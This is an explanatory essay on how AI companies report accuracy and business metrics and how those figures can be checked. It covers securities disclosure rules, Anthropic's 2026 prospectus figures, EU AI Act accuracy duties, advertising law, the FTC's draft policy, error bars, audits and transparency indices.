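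If the company later changes the calculation, the SEC wants it to consider explaining what changed, why, and how the change affected the results. It may also need to recalculate earlier figures so that readers can compare them. Such an explanation would show whether ChatGPT's recent jump in users came partly from a new way of counting.

The law firm Goodwin (2020) quotes another expectation, that published metrics "should not deviate materially" from those that managers use to run the company. So if a company's managers track how often remote workers step in, it should not do as Presto did and give investors only a rate that leaves those workers out.

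The guidance has limited force of its own. The accounting firm EY (2020) notes that it did not change the existing rules, which already require a company to add any information needed to keep a metric from being misleading. SEC staff often enforce such expectations by letter. In one exchange reproduced by the legal publisher JD Supra, they asked a company why its discussion of results left out subscriber and user figures it gave in its earnings calls. The company agreed to revise future filings.

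A prospectus carries more legal risk than a press release. If it contains a false statement that would matter to a reasonable investor, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company cannot. Investors can recover money only for a fall in the share price, so a wrong user count that didn't affect the price would cost the company little.

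Lawsuits over metrics can be expensive even when they do not involve a prospectus. In 2021 Twitter agreed to pay $809.5 million to settle shareholders' claims that it had misled them about how many people used the site and how often. Twitter denied wrongdoing.

Accountants must audit the annual accounts in a prospectus, but they do not have to audit the latest quarterly or half-year accounts, or customer and user counts. The banks underwriting the offering usually ask the accountants to compare some of the unaudited figures with the company's records, because investors can sue the banks too. The accountants report the results privately to the banks.

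### What Anthropic's prospectus defines

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, warns on its cover, as SpaceX's does, that the SEC has not judged its accuracy. Before the filing, Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* listed what investors would want to know, including how many customers were paying and how much use they had committed to by contract. The prospectus and its first amendment disclose both.

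*Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 "organisations and prosumers" each generated at least $100,000 in revenue over the 12 months to 30 September. A prosumer is an individual who uses a product much as a professional would. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) adds that more than 1,900 customers each generated at least $1 million.

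Anthropic had previously counted large customers differently. In a funding announcement, Anthropic (2025) wrote that its number of large accounts, defined as customers with over $100,000 in "run-rate revenue", had grown nearly sevenfold in a year. A run rate projects recent sales over a full year. A customer who spent $9,000 in its first month would have a run rate of $108,000 and count as large under the 2025 definition, despite being far below the prospectus's threshold. A customer who spent $100,000 in November 2025 and then left would still count in the prospectus. A growth rate calculated from the two counts would therefore be meaningless.

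Outsiders cannot recount the customers, but they can check whether the figures are consistent. *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra, reports that the 11,900 customers contributed $26.1 billion, or 74 per cent of revenue over the 12 months. Revenue in the accounts for the same period adds up to about $35.3 billion, and $26.1 billion is 74 per cent of that. The remaining revenue came from about 40 million smaller customers, who paid an average of about $230 each, so most of them are probably individual subscribers.

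Recognised revenue, the amount that accounting rules allow a company to report as earned, also makes it possible to test Anthropic's earlier announcements. The company had often quoted its total run-rate revenue without a formula. Willison (2026) quotes one that Reuters Breakingviews obtained from an unnamed source:

(usage-based sales in the last 28 days × 13) + (monthly subscription sales × 12)

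Another post by Willison (2026) collects Anthropic's announcements of its run rate, which was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and passed $30 billion by early April 2026 and $47 billion in May. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives recognised revenue of $4.7 billion for the first quarter and $11.6 billion for the second, or about $19 billion and $46 billion a year. A run rate that rose from $9 billion to $30 billion during the first quarter should have averaged near $19 billion, and the second-quarter figure fits the May announcement well. The claims therefore hold up as run rates. But Anthropic's sales in 2025 were $4.6 billion, so anyone who took the $9 billion run rate for that year's sales would have overestimated them by a factor of about two.

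A run rate also assumes that customers keep spending. Franzen reports that 80 per cent of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from usage-based sales, and that much of the company's revenue is not backed by long-term commitments. According to Sacra, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of September, less than it had earned in the third quarter.

Anthropic also reports an "adjusted" operating income that excludes share-based pay and non-cash charitable donations. For the first half, Franzen gives an adjusted figure of $1.62 billion and an operating loss of $693 million under standard accounting rules. SEC rules require companies to give the standard figure at least equal prominence and to show how they got from one to the other, a stricter duty than the one for customer counts. Sacra reports an adjusted margin of 15 per cent for the third quarter and about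 $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Including those charges would have reduced the margin to about 3 per cent. Including share-based pay as well gives the $567 million operating loss in the headline of Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

The first version of the prospectus did not include third-quarter results, and some people accused Anthropic of hiding them. Mowshowitz (2026) thought it unrealistic to prepare full statements to the required standard in 26 days, and predicted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the next amendment would include the results. That amendment came a week after the first filing and did include them.

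The prospectus is less precise about the product. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes its claim that the model "reduced customer costs per task by approximately 40%" compared with Claude Opus 5. The sentence does not specify the tasks or whether the average includes failed attempts. If a cheaper model failed twice as often, a customer who had to repeat the work might save nothing. Investors could sue over the claim if it were false and mattered to the share price, so Anthropic had good reason to check it, but readers still need details of the test to verify the figure.

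Prospectuses also contain unflattering figures that companies rarely advertise. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. According to Franzen, Anthropic also disclosed that in October the FTC sent it a demand for information on consumer protection and other subjects, though such a demand is not a finding of wrongdoing.

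### Accuracy declarations under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act creates a similar duty for products. The seller of a high-risk AI system must state the system's accuracy levels, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use. High-risk systems include many that screen job applicants, assess people for loans or mark students' work. A detector that a school uses to catch cheating in tests would probably count as high-risk, but Workado's detector for marketers would not.

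Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe the accuracy a user can expect and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people. A seller in Workado's position would have to mention that its 98 per cent accuracy figure applied to research abstracts. For most high-risk uses, the seller must also put the instructions in a public EU database, but those for policing and migration systems are not made public.

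The Act does not require sellers to publish their test data. Regulators can ask for the technical file, which includes signed and dated test reports, but most sellers of listed systems will assess their own compliance without an outside examiner. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not give a number. A universal minimum would make little sense, because 90 per cent accuracy might be excellent for a hard prediction but dangerously low for a simple one.

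These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys. A system on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly.

The delay is mainly due to missing technical standards. The European Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish them by April 2025, but they were still drafting when the Commission proposed the postponement that November. The standards are supposed to turn broad duties, including those on accuracy and robustness, into methods that engineers can follow. Companies do not have to use them, but those that follow a standard the EU has formally recognised are presumed to comply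 with the part of the law it covers. Without a shared method, two sellers could each declare 95 per cent accuracy and mean quite different things.

### Advertising rules in Britain and the EU

The British advertising code, like US law, requires companies to hold evidence for an objective claim before they publish it. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the industry's self-regulatory body, can have an advertisement withdrawn but cannot fine anyone. Its published rulings usually describe the advertiser's evidence and explain why it was or was not good enough, so outsiders learn more from them than from many settlements. Since April 2025, a government regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, has been able to fine companies up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover for misleading consumers. That power does not cover claims aimed only at businesses, which include many AI claims.

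In EU countries, courts and authorities can require a trader to prove a factual claim made to consumers, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or inadequate. This helps with figures that outsiders cannot check, because the authority does not have to run its own test to show the number is wrong.

Both places apply a stricter rule to comparisons with named competitors, which people must be able to verify. In a 2006 case about supermarket prices, the EU's Court of Justice held that an advertiser who leaves out the details of a comparison must tell people where and how they can readily check them. By that standard, an advertisement claiming that one AI model makes half as many mistakes as a named rival should tell readers where to find the tests behind the claim. A company that advertises "98 per cent accurate" without mentioning a rival has no such duty, even though its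 claim may be just as hard to check.

Italy's competition authority, which enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese company DeepSeek in June 2025 because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent answers. DeepSeek promised clearer and more immediate warnings, and in January 2026 the authority announced that it had made the promises binding and closed the case without finding a violation. DeepSeek still does not have to publish how often its chatbot invents answers.

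### The FTC's draft statement on AI accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC published a draft "Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy In Artificial Intelligence Systems", which concerns companies that alter their AI systems' output to users. Despite its title, it has little to do with advertised accuracy rates. A false claim of 98 per cent accuracy would still fall under the ordinary advertising rules that the FTC applied to Workado.

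The FTC argues that consumers expect objective answers, so a company may deceive them if it secretly adjusts its system to serve an ideological aim. The agency also worries that state laws could push companies to make such changes. In December 2025, President Trump ordered it to prepare a statement on the subject.

R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) supports part of this. The institute, a free-market research group, agrees that a patchwork of state laws would be costly and cites more than 1,800 pending AI bills nationwide. But it opposes what it calls federal "algorithmic speech policing" and wants the FTC to deal narrowly with states that interfere with interstate commerce.

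The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants the FTC to withdraw its draft AI policy. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) argues that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth" and should return to its core work of protecting consumers.

The critics have the better case on measurement, because an accuracy figure requires an agreed answer for each item and many politically disputed questions have none. The FTC has a stronger case when a company promises neutral answers but secretly instructs its model to favour one side, because the agency can compare the promise with the instructions. That comparison would not give a buyer an error rate either.

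### System cards and better test reports

Leading AI companies publish a system card or model card with most major releases. These documents can run to hundreds of pages and often include failures that the launch announcement leaves out. But each company chooses its own tests, settings and level of detail. OpenAI, for example, did not disclose the number of test items behind GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate.

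Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful AI models to publish a report with each new model. The report must describe things like the model's intended uses, and the largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks. The report does not have to include an accuracy figure.

Medical researchers have more experience with reporting standards. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 checklist for randomised trials of AI, added 14 items to an older checklist for trials in general. Researchers should, for instance, state which version of the software they tested, analyse its errors and explain whether others can access it. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines* (Martindale et al., 2024) examined 65 trials and found that the median trial reported 90 per cent of the items.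 The software's version and availability were among the items researchers most often left out, although anyone repeating a test needs both. Only 3 of the 52 journals involved explicitly endorsed or required the checklist.

Error bars are one of the cheapest improvements. If the items are independent, the usual 95 per cent margin for a score p on n items is about:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

A score of 90 per cent on 500 items has a margin of error of about plus or minus 2.6 percentage points. The margin is larger when items come in groups. Suppose the 500 items are 100 documents with five questions each, and a model that misreads a document gets all five wrong. The test then has only 100 independent results, and the margin grows to about 5.9 points. Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that accounting for this grouping can more than triple the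 uncertainty on popular benchmarks.

Many benchmarks still lack error bars. *BetterBench* (Reuel et al., 2024) assessed 24 benchmarks and found that most did not report the statistical significance of their results or make those results easy to replicate. Error bars also account only for chance variation, so Workado could have attached a very small margin to its 98 per cent figure and the figure would still have been wrong for marketing copy.

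Researchers can also register a study before they run it, as Magesh and colleagues did with their legal questions. If they also commit to a main measure, they will find it harder to drop an unwelcome result. There is some evidence from medicine that these steps help. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, compared large heart-disease trials from before and after 2000, when registration became standard. Seventeen of the 30 earlier trials found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 later ones. Better treatments for the comparison group may explain part of that fall.

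Registration is less reliable for a company that tests its own software. A drug company cannot secretly run a five-year trial on thousands of patients and then register it, but a software company can run a benchmark overnight, see a good result, and register the same test the next morning. Registration works much better if an outside party controls the test questions.

### Transparency scores and paid audits

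The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed many of the questions, so the fall does not prove that the same companies became more secretive. The wide range in scores suggests that many companies could disclose much more than they do.

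The index scores companies on how much they disclose, regardless of the figures themselves. A company with a poor product could therefore outscore one with an excellent product if it described its test fully and the other kept its methods private. A buyer can use the index to judge how much information there will be to check, but not whether that information is accurate.

An audit goes further, since someone outside examines the evidence, but a law requiring one does not guarantee that the public will see it. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports for only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion over whether it covers their software.

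A company usually chooses and pays its auditor, who may then hesitate to deliver bad news. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and sent other staff to repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result shows that audit arrangements can matter a great deal but does not isolate the effect of payment.

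Refusing payment does not make an evaluator fully independent. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it decided which evidence METR could see and publish. An evaluator who criticises a company may also fear losing access to its next model. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, OpenAI will have to pay for its yearly audits but cannot legally withhold the data the auditor needs.

### Companies' reasons for secrecy

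Protecting trade secrets is one of the three main reasons companies give for withholding their evidence. It has some merit, but it is a poor reason for publishing a percentage alone, because a company reveals little by stating how many test items it used, where they came from and which version it tested.

Privacy is a better reason to withhold the raw data. Pieces could not post 300,000 hospital summaries online, and removing patients' names might not protect people with rare conditions. The company could instead let independent physicians examine a random sample under a confidentiality agreement and publish their results.

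Companies also keep test questions private to keep them out of training data. A company can still publish a digital fingerprint of its test file in advance, which is a short code that anyone with the file can calculate. Changing even one question changes the code, so once the company retires the test and releases the file, outsiders can confirm that the questions are the original ones. They cannot tell from the fingerprint whether the company also ran other tests and discarded them.

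Even an honest audit may describe a version that the company has since replaced. A version number helps only if customers trust the company to run that version. Sacra reports that in November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype for proving cryptographically that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model. Anthropic describes it as intermediate research and has no plans to deploy it.
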